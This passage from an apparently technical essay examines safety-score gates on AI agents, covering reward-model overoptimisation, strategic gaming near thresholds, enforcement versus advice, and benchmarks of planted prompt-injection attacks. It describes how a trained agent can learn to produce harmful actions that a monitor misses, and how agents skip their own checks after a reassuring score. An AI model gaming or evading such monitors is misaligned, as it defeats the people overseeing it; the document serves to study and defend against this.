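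The scorer doesn't change, and it would still catch 95 percent of the harmful proposals in the original mix, but it catches none of the harmful ones that the trained agent makes. After the first round the gate's log shows no blocks, which is also what a company would see with a perfectly safe agent. Real training is more gradual, and a model may learn from blocked actions to avoid similar ones that the scorer would have missed. But a miss rate measured before training needn't apply afterwards.

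*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, from 2022, contains the classic measurements of training against a flawed score. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of comparisons Gao and colleagues needed, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 series against a proxy and checked the results with the large model. They optimised either by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself.

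With both methods the true score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which indicates how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The true score followed

R = d(α − βd)

when they picked the best of n answers, and

R = d(α − β log d)

with reinforcement learning, where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The first formula peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. They chose this formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

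When the best of n answers wins, d is the square root of ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n. It is 2.4 for 1,000 answers and 3.2 for 60,000, so sixty times as many attempts move the distribution only 30 percent further. Reinforcement learning can go much further because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced. (The distances aren't directly comparable, since reinforcement learning needed a larger d both to improve the true score and to ruin it.)

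Larger proxies and more training data gave better true scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also tried a common precaution, a penalty for moving far from the original model. It had about the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the true score at a given distance from the original model, though they cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

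These experiments show that training can exploit a learned score. But they are now old, and they rewarded every increase in the proxy, whereas a gate doesn't reward increases above τ, so their curves don't predict how quickly an agent would learn to exploit a gate.

In their recent survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for agents that use a learned model to predict the results of their actions, as SafePred's scorer does. They warn that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, and that an agent trained on a model's predictions can retain the model's biases even when it no longer consults the model. If so, a company that replaces a faulty scorer may still have an agent with habits that the old scorer rewarded. The warning is general and does not measure how often this happens. The same concern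 applies to any monitor whose verdicts developers use in training, because training can reward unsafe behaviour that the monitor fails to recognise as well as safe behaviour.

### A game between the rule and its subjects

Someone who knows the rule can do better than trial and error. Hardt and colleagues begin with the example of a school that notices pupils from homes with many books do well, and starts using the number of books in admissions. Parents who learn of this can buy an attic full of books that nobody will read.

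They describe the situation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury wants to reproduce a true classification h, which is +1 for those who deserve acceptance and −1 for the others, and goes first by publishing a rule f. Contestant then has the chance to change an input x into another input Δ(x), at a cost c(x, Δ(x)) that both players know. Jury's payoff is the probability that

f(Δ(x)) = h(x),

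so what counts is whether the original input deserved acceptance. Contestant's payoff is the average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)). Moving from −1 to +1 is a gain of 2, so Contestant changes a rejected input only if some acceptable input costs less than 2 to reach.

Suppose a company scores 1,000 suppliers and automatically pays those that pass. The suppliers' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and suppliers at 0.7 or above deserve to pass. Passing is worth £100 to a supplier. Extra paperwork can raise the score without making the supplier more trustworthy. It costs £50 for each 0.1, so no supplier will raise its score by more than 0.2.

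| Cut-off | Who raises their score | Unqualified suppliers accepted | Qualified suppliers rejected | Cost to qualified suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Nobody | 0 | 0 | £0 |
| 0.7 | Everyone who gains by it | 200 | 0 | £0 |
| 0.9 | Everyone who gains by it | 0 | 0 | £10,000 |
| 0.9 | Only unqualified suppliers | 0 | 200 | £20,000 |

If the company leaves the cut-off at 0.7, suppliers with true scores between 0.5 and 0.7 buy extra paperwork and pass. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 puts it beyond their reach and restores perfect accuracy, but qualified suppliers with true scores between 0.7 and 0.9 then have to buy the paperwork. Suppliers spend £10,000 on it in total either way, but with the higher cut-off the money comes from those that should pass instead of those that should fail. If the qualified suppliers refuse to buy the paperwork, or don't know they need to, 200 of the 300 fail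 and lose £100 each.

The case in the last row could realistically occur with a gate on an agent's actions. An agent that has learned how to score well would pass at 0.9, while one that describes its actions plainly would be blocked much more often. The stricter gate would then favour the agent with more practice at getting high scores.

Moving the cut-off works in the third row because the suppliers' costs have a simple form. Hardt and colleagues call a cost separable if it can be written as

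c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)),

where one number depends only on the new input and the other only on the old one. For such costs they give an efficient algorithm that learns a nearly optimal rule from labelled examples. For costs in general, they prove that even approximating the best rule closely is computationally intractable, on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP.

They tested the method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough model of how much spammers would lose by changing their messages. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed losses were somewhat wrong. Usefully, some changes defeat the spammer's purpose. A message meant to spread a malicious link is worthless without the link. Similarly, a forger can easily reword an invoice but can't replace the forged account number without giving up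 the money.

### When the designer misjudges the cost of gaming

The company in the example knew exactly how far suppliers could raise their scores. If it had guessed 0.1 instead of 0.2, it would have set the cut-off at 0.8 and accepted 100 unqualified suppliers. Assuming the worst about suppliers can also harm qualified ones. If the company had guessed 0.3, it would have set the cut-off at 1.0 and rejected 100 qualified suppliers, because those between 0.7 and 0.8 couldn't have reached it.

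Small errors in the assumed costs can do much more damage when there are many features. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2024) considers designers who must commit to a single rule before seeing how people respond. It proves that for any error in the assumed costs, however small, there is a set of cases in which a rule that would be perfect under those costs does no better than a coin toss under the true ones. The paper constructs these cases to be as bad as possible, but it also finds large losses with ordinary bell-curve data when there are many features.

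Errors in estimating the cost of changing a feature matter mostly when the feature is cheap to change. The distance a subject will move a feature equals the gain from passing divided by the cost per unit. If passing is worth £100 and the feature costs £500 per unit, a £10 error in that cost can change the calculated distance from 0.2 to 0.204 units. If the feature costs only £20 per unit, the same error can change the distance from 5 to 10 units.

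Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose choosing the rule with the best worst-case result across a range of plausible costs, and they give efficient algorithms for finding it. If the company knows only that suppliers can add between 0.1 and 0.3 to their scores, this method gives a cut-off of 0.9, which makes at most 100 errors wherever the true figure falls in that range. This cut-off treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If accepting an unqualified supplier is 50 times as bad as rejecting a qualified one, the cut-off rises to 0.996, and the company may reject nearly 200 of its 300 qualified suppliers.

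### Giving manipulable data less weight

Shifting the cut-off also fails when some subjects are better at gaming than others. Suppose half of the suppliers can add 0.2 to their scores and the other half can add nothing. A cut-off of 0.7 accepts 100 unqualified suppliers that can game, a cut-off of 0.9 rejects 100 qualified suppliers that can't, and every cut-off in between makes 100 errors in total. No cut-off does better, because the score alone can't separate these two groups.

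Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, examine what a designer should do about this lost information. In their model each subject has a natural value η, which the designer wants to know, and a gaming ability γ. The designer sees only the data x and responds with an allocation y, such as a search ranking or the size of a scholarship:

y = βx + β₀.

The weight β determines how much a higher x is worth to the subject, so it also determines how much gaming there is:

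x = η + mβγ,

where m expresses how easy the data is to manipulate. The designer wants the average of (y − η)² to be as small as possible. If η and γ are uncorrelated, both have a variance of 1 and m is also 1, then with the best β₀ this average is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the loss from giving too little weight to real differences between subjects. The second term comes from differences in gaming ability, and it grows quickly with the weight β because a larger β both encourages gaming and passes more of it on to the result.

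| Weight β | How the designer arrives at it | Loss | Weight that would best fit the resulting data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the data | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | Fits data collected before anyone gamed it | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.68 | Keeps refitting as behaviour changes | 0.318 | 0.68 |
| 0.59 | Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.289 | 0.74 |

A designer who trusts the original data completely does as badly here as one who ignores it. If the designer refits the weight after each change in behaviour, it eventually settles at 0.68, where it best fits the data it produces. A lower weight does better. Because 0.68 is the best fit, lowering the weight slightly barely worsens the fit, but it reduces gaming, which makes the data noticeably more informative. The best weight is 0.59, which reduces the loss by another 9 percent.

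The designer has to commit to the weight of 0.59, because analyses of new data will keep supporting a higher one. There is less gaming at 0.59, so an analyst who examines the latest records will conclude that the weight should be 0.74. If the company raises it to 0.74, gaming increases again. A company that routinely retrains its scorer on recent logs is likely to undo the benefit this way.

The adjustment is often small. When natural value and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the best weight is at least about 79 percent of the weight that refitting would produce, although both approach zero as the data becomes easier to manipulate. The best weight can instead exceed the refitted weight if the designer values the ability to game, as a college might if the pupils who study hardest for a test also do well in later courses.

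Frankel and Kartik prove their result for allocations that rise in a straight line with the data, not for cut-offs. A gate can't give its only score less weight without also changing τ. The closest equivalent is probably to have the scorer rely less on things the agent can rewrite freely, such as its stated reason for a payment, and more on things it can't, such as the bank's records.

### Mortgages on either side of 620

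Evidence from institutions shows that a cut-off can change behaviour in other ways too. In US mortgage lending, a FICO score summarises a borrower's credit history in one number, nearly always between 500 and 800. A higher score means lower risk. In the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac issued guidelines that cautioned against lending to borrowers with scores below 620. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) compared loans on either side of this cut-off.

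The study used more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006 that lenders had sold to investors. Borrowers with credit scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally creditworthy, so without a cut-off at 620 the two groups should look nearly the same. Among loans made with little proof of income or assets, there were on average about 110 percent more just above 620 than just below. The loans just above 620 should have been very slightly safer, but their default rate within two years was 10 to 25 percent higher, where the average rate was about 5 percent.

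Keys and colleagues argue that investors were more willing to buy loans to borrowers who scored above 620, so lenders had less reason to check these borrowers carefully. A lender can easily pass a score on to an investor, but not a loan officer's judgement about whether someone's income will last. In support of this, they found no such difference in defaults among fully documented loans, where a similar cut-off at 600 doubled the number of loans. They don't think borrowers manipulated their scores, partly because raising a FICO score takes three to six months.

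Bubb and Kaufman dispute the cause. Their data also included loans that lenders had kept, so they could check whether lenders were more likely to sell loans just above the cut-off. For loans made between 2003 and 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at the 620 cut-off, from a base of 23.2 percent, but the share of loans sold fell by 0.6 points. The cut-off also persisted in 2008 and 2009, after private investors had almost stopped buying mortgages.

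Bubb and Kaufman think that lenders were following the guidelines directly, and that this was a reasonable use of scarce staff time. A thorough check has a fixed cost, so it is worth making only for riskier applicants. The office has the same choice. If a £20 check detects 80 percent of forgeries, it is worth making on a £4,000 invoice when the chance of forgery exceeds 0.625 percent. The office therefore checks an invoice with a 0.65 percent chance, which reduces the risk to about 0.13 percent, but pays one with a 0.60 percent chance unchecked. Forgeries are more than four times as common among paid invoices just below the threshold as among those just above it, even though nobody has gamed anything.

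The two sides also disagree about the effects of Georgia's and New Jersey's laws against predatory lending. Keys and colleagues found that the jump in the number of loans shrank while the laws were in force and returned afterwards, as their explanation predicts. Bubb and Kaufman reply that the laws restricted risky lending directly and had no effect on the share of loans sold. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) used data that included loans kept by banks and again found that selling loans affected screening in the subprime market for poorly documented loans, through both the share of loans sold and how quickly lenders sold them.

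The dispute matters less for gates than for financial regulation, because in both explanations lenders checked borrowers less carefully above the line. Adding a gate could have the same effect. If the agent's developers or the staff who review payments treat a pass as proof of safety, they may drop checks that used to catch what the scorer misses. More harm would then get through overall, even though the scorer's error rates had not changed.

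### Exam marks just below the pass line

In New York's high schools, the teachers who marked the Regents exams responded to the cut-off. The exams are marked out of 100, and in the years studied, pupils needed at least 55 or 65 in five core subjects to graduate, depending on the diploma and the year they started. Until 2012, teachers at a pupil's own school marked the papers. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) looked for unusual jumps in the number of pupils at these pass marks in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*.

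They estimate that between 2004 and 2010, teachers inflated more than 40 percent of the core-subject scores that would have fallen just below a pass mark, or about 6 percent of all the tests. Pupils could hardly have aimed for an exact mark, because only the markers had the charts that converted points into final scores. The share of borderline scores that teachers inflated varied by school, from 24 percent near the bottom of the range to almost 60 percent near the top.

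Two reforms help identify the cause. The rules had required a second marking of maths and science papers that scored between 60 and 64, just short of a pass. In 2011 the state ordered schools to stop re-marking papers just below the pass mark, and manipulation fell by about 80 percent. In 2012 it moved marking to teachers from other schools, and the manipulation disappeared.

Re-marking only the exam papers that narrowly fail raises the pass rate, even when every marker is honest. If a borderline paper has a 30 percent chance of passing each time someone marks it, re-marking it after a fail raises that chance to 51 percent. Claude Code's auto mode has the same asymmetry, because its second stage can release a harmful action but can't catch one that the first stage missed.

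Dee and colleagues found that school accountability rules and performance pay couldn't explain the inflated scores, and concluded that many teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing. Inflating a score made a pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to take the courses required for a more advanced diploma, apparently because some pupils moved on without learning the basics.

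### From people to software agents

These percentages don't estimate how often an agent would game a gate. The lenders had profits to protect and the teachers cared about their pupils, but an agent may have no comparable motive. The training example shows that an agent can game a gate without one. There are also people with motives around every agent, such as the forger who writes the invoice, the developer whose manager counts false blocks, and the clerk who can release a blocked payment.

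The largest difference is probably the effort each attempt takes. A borrower needs months to raise a credit score, but an agent can rewrite a proposal in seconds. If the paperwork in the supplier example cost 5 pence for each 0.1 instead of £50, every supplier could reach every cut-off, and moving the cut-off would achieve nothing. For software agents, the theory's advice to raise τ is less useful than its emphasis on information that is hard or impossible for the agent to change.

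A lender that learns how a rule works can use that knowledge for years, but an agent that begins each session with no memory of earlier blocks can use feedback only within that session, unless it keeps notes or its developers train it on the records. If they train it, every copy of the agent may acquire the same habit at once. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the problem would be easier if everyone were equally able to game the score, because the designer could subtract the same inflation from every score. But an agent's ability to raise a score probably varies with the kind of action, so a uniform correction seems unlikely to work.

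Both theories also assume that raising the score leaves the underlying quality unchanged, which is often false for an agent. If the gate blocks a payment to a new account and the agent phones the supplier before trying again, the higher score reflects a safer payment. A company that treated every improved score as gaming would discourage the repairs the feedback is meant to produce. To tell repairs from gaming, someone has to check whether the payment became safer, which the score alone can't show.

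A company can plot how many actions in its gate's records receive each score and look for a sudden jump at τ, the same method that exposed the mortgage and exam cut-offs. A jump suggests that somebody or something is responding to the cut-off, but doesn't identify who or what. The people being scored weren't responsible in either the mortgage or the exam case, so the company should examine the scorer and its staff as well as the agent. A smooth plot doesn't rule out gaming. SafePred's scorer gave every replacement action in the printed cases a perfect score, and an agent that gamed a scorer like that could get top scores and leave no cluster near τ.

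## Is it safer to enforce the score or to offer it as advice?

Enforcing the score is safer when the scorer judges actions better than the agent does, and offering it as advice is safer when the agent can tell which scores are wrong. An enforced threshold blocks a payment that fails it even if text planted in an email has misled the agent. The company also needs only a log of scores and actions to check that the threshold was enforced.

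*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea furthest. Its gate checks every tool call against rules written in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, and the paper proves that a call runs only if the rules allow it. In simulated customer-service tasks, agents built on five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something when they ran without the gate, and none when they ran with it. Replaying the logs reproduced all 7,720 of the gate's decisions.

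That proof covers written rules, but a safety score usually comes from a model. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that safeguards based on language models can make violations less likely but can't guarantee that none will occur. A score gate applies a fixed rule, s ≥ τ, but s comes from a fallible model. An audit can confirm that the gate blocked every payment scoring below 0.3 without showing whether those payments were dangerous.

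The argument for offering the score as advice is that the agent may have evidence the scorer never received, such as the signed letter about the supplier's new account. Scorers also misjudge evidence they do receive. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that its guard model can give too much weight to sensitive tools or suspicious surroundings and too little to what the user authorised. In 79 of the errors it analyses, the agent had handled the suspicious material safely. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) studies chat answers rather than actions. It puts a risk label and an explanation before the user's request and lets the model decide how to respond, arguing that automatic refusals can suppress useful answers.

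The cost rule shows how good the agent's judgment has to be for advice to be better than enforcement. The gate in the earlier example made 90 correct blocks and 495 false ones in 10,000 actions. Suppose the company turns these blocks into warnings, and the agent overrides 90 percent of the false ones and 10 percent of the correct ones. That avoids about 446 false blocks but lets nine more harmful actions through. If a missed harm is as bad as 50 false blocks, the nine harmful actions are as bad as 450 false blocks, so advice and enforcement are about equally good. For advice to be better in this example, the agent has to override false warnings at more than nine times the rate it overrides correct ones.

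### A direct comparison

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, ran the same agents in three settings:

- With no prediction, the agent acts on its own reasoning.
- With advice, the agent can ask a predictor about an action before taking it. The agent may ignore the answer, and it may never ask.
- With enforcement, the predictor checks every eligible action. The gate sends a blocked action back with feedback, and the predictor checks each revised version again.

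The environment's ordinary permissions apply in all three settings. The predictor follows SafePred's approach and returns a risk score, a risk judgment, the rules the action would break and the reasons, so the experiment tests much more than a score alone. In the main comparison, the same model serves as both agent and predictor.

The digital tasks come from HarnessAudit, a benchmark of office-like work in which rules limit the agent's use of tools, files and private information. Its safety adherence score is 100 minus capped penalties for violations, so a score of 76.8 doesn't mean that 76.8 percent of actions were safe. The completion score gives partial credit.

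| Agent | Safety adherence: no prediction | Advice | Enforcement | Task completion: no prediction | Advice | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Enforcement gave all four agents their highest safety score, with gains of 2.7 to 10.1 points over no prediction. Advice raised the score for two agents and lowered it for the other two. Enforcement reduced GLM's completion score by 8.4 points and Terra's by 4.7, but hardly changed Gemini's. The score for how well the agents chose and used their tools changed by less than three points in every case.

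Some of these differences may be due to chance. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the Qwen baseline for other comparisons, its safety score was 77.4 and 78.8 instead of 76.8, a range of 2 points. Gemini's gain of 0.6 points with advice is smaller than that range, and its gain of 2.7 with enforcement is not much larger. Qwen's loss with advice is more convincing because it recurred when other models made the predictions. Its safety score fell by 5.9 points with Gemini as the predictor and by 4.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Enforcement raised the score by 2.7 and 3.7 points in the same tests.

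Terra's 6.5-point drop in completion with advice is harder to explain. It used the prediction tool in only a quarter of its runs, so if the other runs were unaffected, completion in that quarter must have fallen by about 26 points on average. Chance may account for part of the drop, or merely having the tool available may have distracted the agent.

The household tasks come from IS-Bench, where an agent works in a simulated home. The most useful measure is confirmed safe success, the share of all runs in which the agent completed the task and the safety checks confirmed it did so safely. Enforcement raised this share from 20.4 to 33.0 percent for Gemini, but the share fell from 28.3 to 21.2 percent for GLM, from 27.5 to 26.0 for Terra and from 23.0 to 22.4 for Qwen.

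Terra's result rose from 29.4 to 31.6 percent on another measure, which excludes runs where the checks were inconclusive about whether the agent had succeeded safely. This apparent improvement comes from a smaller denominator, since the two measures together imply that the share of runs with a clear outcome fell from about 93 to 82 percent.

Terra's runs also show how noisy the household results are. Terra's confirmed safe success fell by 5.5 points when advice was available, although none of those runs included a request for a prediction. Predictions can't have caused that fall, so differences of this size in the household tasks are weak evidence about the effect of predictions.

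Enforcement also used more tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) than advice did. On the digital tasks, enforcement used an average of 850,000 tokens per task, about 6.3 times as many as with no prediction, while advice used 2.1 times that baseline. On the household tasks, enforcement used 3.2 times as many tokens as with no prediction, and advice added only about 2 percent because the agents seldom asked for it.

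### Safety through obstruction

An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, so a gate can get a high safety score by preventing work. Zhao and colleagues showed this by altering the predictions while leaving enforcement in place. In one test, they reversed the predictions, so the gate blocked actions rated harmless and allowed those rated risky, and the feedback changed to match. In another, they ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and based the feedback on what happened there. Each cell below gives safety adherence, then task completion.

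| Feedback on digital tasks | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal, enforced | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed, enforced | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| From a trial run, enforced | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

The reversed gate had a higher safety score than the normal one for all three agents, and a perfect score with Gemini. Anyone comparing only safety scores would choose it. It probably scored so well because predictors judge most actions harmless, so reversing their verdicts blocks most actions, and agents rarely get far enough to do damage.

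Zhao and colleagues also replaced the explanations with unrelated text. Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, and its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They take this as evidence that safety gains don't depend on agents properly using a prediction's content. The evidence is weaker than it may appear because the test kept the predictor's original judgment of whether the action was risky. The gate could still stop the right actions, but the agent no longer had the information it needed to repair them. The same change lowered both scores for Gemini.

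The trial runs did little for Qwen and GLM, but they raised Gemini's safety score by 10.2 points and its completion score by 1.5 over normal enforcement. Obstruction can't explain both gains, which suggests that better information can make a gate safer without stopping more work, at least for some agents. Violations still occurred because a trial of one action doesn't cover what the agent does next.

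Sankar and colleagues measured how much a gate obstructs harmless tasks when it works as designed. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, they let agents read a customer's records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but the success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, the attack success rate fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent, and agents completed about 75 percent of harmless tasks with or without the gate. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the read-only setting overstates the protection a company would get from a policy that lets agents do their jobs.

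A measure that requires a run to be both safe and complete, like confirmed safe success, avoids this problem because an idle agent scores zero on it. Separate averages for safety and completion are less informative, because if both are 80 percent, the share of runs that are both safe and complete could be anywhere from 60 to 80 percent.

### When a good score replaces a check

The earlier calculation assumed that advice matters only when the scorer gives a warning. A reassuring score can also do harm if the agent relaxes its own checks, as mortgage lenders did for borrowers with credit scores just above 620.

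Suppose 2 percent of an agent's filings would break a rule, and its own check catches 80 percent of these, leaving 0.4 percent. The company adds a predictor that detects half of the violations and never gives a false warning. If the agent heeds every warning and still checks the other filings, violations fall to 0.2 percent. If it skips its own check whenever the predictor gives no warning, violations rise to 1 percent, so the advice makes the agent less safe even though every warning is correct.

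Zhao and colleagues publish records of agents treating predictions this way. One agent had drafted a compliance report and consulted the predictor because filing it would be irreversible. The predictor returned a risk of zero, a safety score of 1. The agent took this as an endorsement and filed the report unchanged. The benchmark's evaluator recorded a violation of an access rule. Another agent was appealing to have a video restored. After a zero-risk prediction, it declared that all the procedural conditions had been met and submitted the appeal unchanged. The evaluator recorded a violation in that run too.

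Reassurance isn't always misplaced. In another case, an agent published a statement after a zero-risk prediction, but it had already verified the claims and reviewed the risks, and the evaluator found no violation. These are selected examples, so we can't tell from them how often reassurance causes harm. An agent's written reasoning may also differ from what produced its decision.

The more risks a predictor misses, the less reassuring its predictions should be. Zhao and colleagues tested seven predictors on recorded runs and found that overall accuracy was a poor guide to how many risks they missed. For example, if 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that never warns is 95 percent accurate but misses all five. Several predictors also detected fewer risks when they had to look beyond the current action, up to five actions ahead in the digital tasks and two in the household ones. Looking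 ahead is harder partly because the predictor must guess both the agent's future actions and their consequences.

Enforcement can also fail when an unsafe action scores above the threshold. In one household run, the agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the pour, and the feedback was to switch off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the predictor gave a risk of 0.45, or s = 0.55, and the gate allowed the pour because s was above the threshold of τ = 0.3. The strip was still live, and the run failed both the safety check and the final check of the task.

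The predictor's explanation for the lower risk was partly that pouring was the core of the task, which has no bearing on whether it was safe. The explanation also included a statement that the risk was below the blocking threshold, τ. A language model that is given τ may produce a score to fit a verdict it has already reached, so a company has reason to keep the threshold out of the scorer's instructions.

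### How agents use predictions they can ask for

Advice can help only if the agent consults the predictor. The four agents did so in 25 to 47 percent of runs in the digital tasks, and in zero to 16 percent in the household tasks. In the digital tasks, the agents changed their next proposed action after 88 to 95 percent of consultations, but Zhao and colleagues recorded corrections from unsafe to safe in at most 20 percent of the relevant cases, and in none for Terra.

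*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour where safety wasn't at issue. The researchers gave nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families a simulator they could consult before acting. The tasks included grid puzzles, navigation and moving objects with a robot arm. The simulator for these tasks was a copy of the real environment, so inaccurate predictions can't explain the results.

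Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in 99.6 percent of runs, GPT-5 in 21 percent and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 7 percent. Access to it lowered the average success rates of six models by 4 to 8 percentage points, left one model's rate unchanged and raised the other two models' rates by 1 or 2 points. On questions about images, where the simulator was a video generator, most models rarely used it, and GPT-5 never did.

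Qian and colleagues compared runs with and without the simulator and found that it sometimes improved the agents' plans. More often, agents planned over and over without making progress, or misread what the simulation showed. Agents also tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it. If the guess was wrong, a plausible simulation could strengthen the mistake, much as a zero-risk prediction did for the agent with the compliance report. GPT-4o assigned most of these explanations, and its main explanation matched a human's in 82 percent of the 60 cases checked.

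When told to simulate every action before taking it, all nine models did worse than they had without a simulator, by 9 to 25 percentage points. Part of this loss probably comes from the rules of the experiment, because each simulation used one of the 15 turns allowed per run. GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulations in runs of 14.4 turns, which left it about two real actions, and its success rate fell from 27 to 4 percent. An agent with more turns might have lost less.

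Qian and colleagues required agents to look at a prediction but never blocked an action because of one. Their results count against the assumption that agents make good use of accurate predictions, but they don't show whether blocking actions would have helped.

### What the comparisons leave open

In the study by Zhao and colleagues, enforcement differs from advice in two ways. The predictor checks every eligible action, whereas an agent offered advice can avoid the prediction altogether, and the result of the check is binding. Enforcement might have done better only because the predictions reached the agent more often. A setting in which the agent always received the prediction but could ignore it would separate the effect of receiving the prediction from the effect of having to follow it.

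*EviACT* (2026) compares enforcement with advice in software repair. Both versions of its system run the same checks, such as whether a proposed fix compiles, and always give the agent the results. In the enforced version, a failed check also stops the agent from moving on. Across 300 software bugs and three runs, agents fixed 81.0 percent with enforcement and 72.7 percent with advice. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was 5.7 to 11.1 percentage points, so enforcement itself seems to have helped. But code that doesn't compile is almost certainly wrong, so an agent gains little from being free to ignore that check. A safety score is right much less often. The tests also measured whether fixes worked, not whether they were safe.

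*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a rating on its own. Its guard model rates each proposed tool call as safe, controversial or unsafe, and also explains whether the user's request is harmful and whether the call seems to follow from an attack. The paper compares the rating alone with the full explanation, using an agent built on Qwen2.5-14B and attacks planted in outside text.

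| What the agent receives | Attacks that succeed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.5% | 52.3% |
| Rating only | 26.0% | 52.5% |
| Rating and explanation | 7.0% | 58.1% |

The rating alone prevented most of the attacks without reducing the work done, and adding the explanation prevented most of the rest. A rating without an explanation can therefore be useful, although its three labels carry less information than a score between 0 and 1 and leave no threshold to adjust. Mou and colleagues add that agents sometimes fail to take the guard's feedback fully into account.

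They also compared feedback with a system that ended the whole task when the same guard model detected a problem. With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo, another benchmark of planted instructions, attacks succeeded about 1 percent of the time either way. The agent completed 42.8 percent of user tasks with feedback and 20.8 percent when detection ended the task. Much of the drop in completed tasks under enforcement may therefore come from what happens after a block. A gate that stops one action and lets the agent continue is milder than one that ends the task.

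Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues gave agents only a number, and neither varied τ while keeping the scorer and the agent the same. Without such a test, we can't tell whether GLM and Terra lost work under enforcement because the score was binding or because the threshold was badly placed. A more lenient τ might have kept most of the safety gain and recovered most of the lost work, but it might also have let through more violations than advice did.

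## Do stronger agents use an imperfect score better than weaker ones?

A company that moves its office agent to a more capable model will often keep the old scorer. Whether the system becomes safer depends on three of the agent's abilities, which may improve at different rates. The first is reading the score correctly, so that it doesn't mistake 0.8 on an uncalibrated scale for an 80 percent chance of safety. The second is recognising when a score is wrong. The third is finding actions that score higher than they should, which the agent may get better at even if it isn't trying to.

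If the company enforces the score, an agent that recognises scoring errors can act on them only when the score is too high. It can withdraw payment for a forged invoice that scored too high, but it can't pay a genuine invoice that scored too low. Finding overrated actions matters whether the score is binding or advisory.

Suppose the old agent proposes 100 harmful actions in 10,000 and the gate misses 10 of them. The new agent has better judgement and proposes only 50. If the 50 it no longer proposes are all crude ones that the gate would have blocked, the gate still misses 10, so its miss rate doubles to 20 percent without any gaming. If the new agent has also found some harmful actions that the scorer overrates, 15 of its 50 might pass. More harmful actions then get through than before, but the company could easily mistake the drop in correct blocks in the gate's log, from 90 to 35, for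 progress.

### Deference to a tool that knows more

*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) reports that larger models defer more to a tool. The agents assigned research papers to one of 40 subject categories, and could consult a graph neural network trained on papers and the citations between them. One call returned the network's predicted category and its confidence. Another returned an anomaly score, and the agents were told in their instructions that a higher score meant the network was more likely to be wrong.

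The agents ran on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, could barely call the tool. The agent's answer matched the network's 60 percent of the time with 1.5 billion parameters, 97 percent with 3 billion and 98 percent with 7 billion. In 83 percent of queries, the 7-billion-parameter model made only one call, to get the predicted category, and did not check the anomaly score.

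The accuracy figures make what looks like blind trust more defensible. The table groups the papers by how many of their neighbours in the citation network share their category.

| Neighbours in the same category | 7B model alone | Network alone | 7B model with the network | 7B model with a neighbour lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 16% | 30% | 29% | 13% |
| 30–70% | 20% | 44% | 44% | 40% |
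| 70% or more | 42% | 71% | 71% | 81% |

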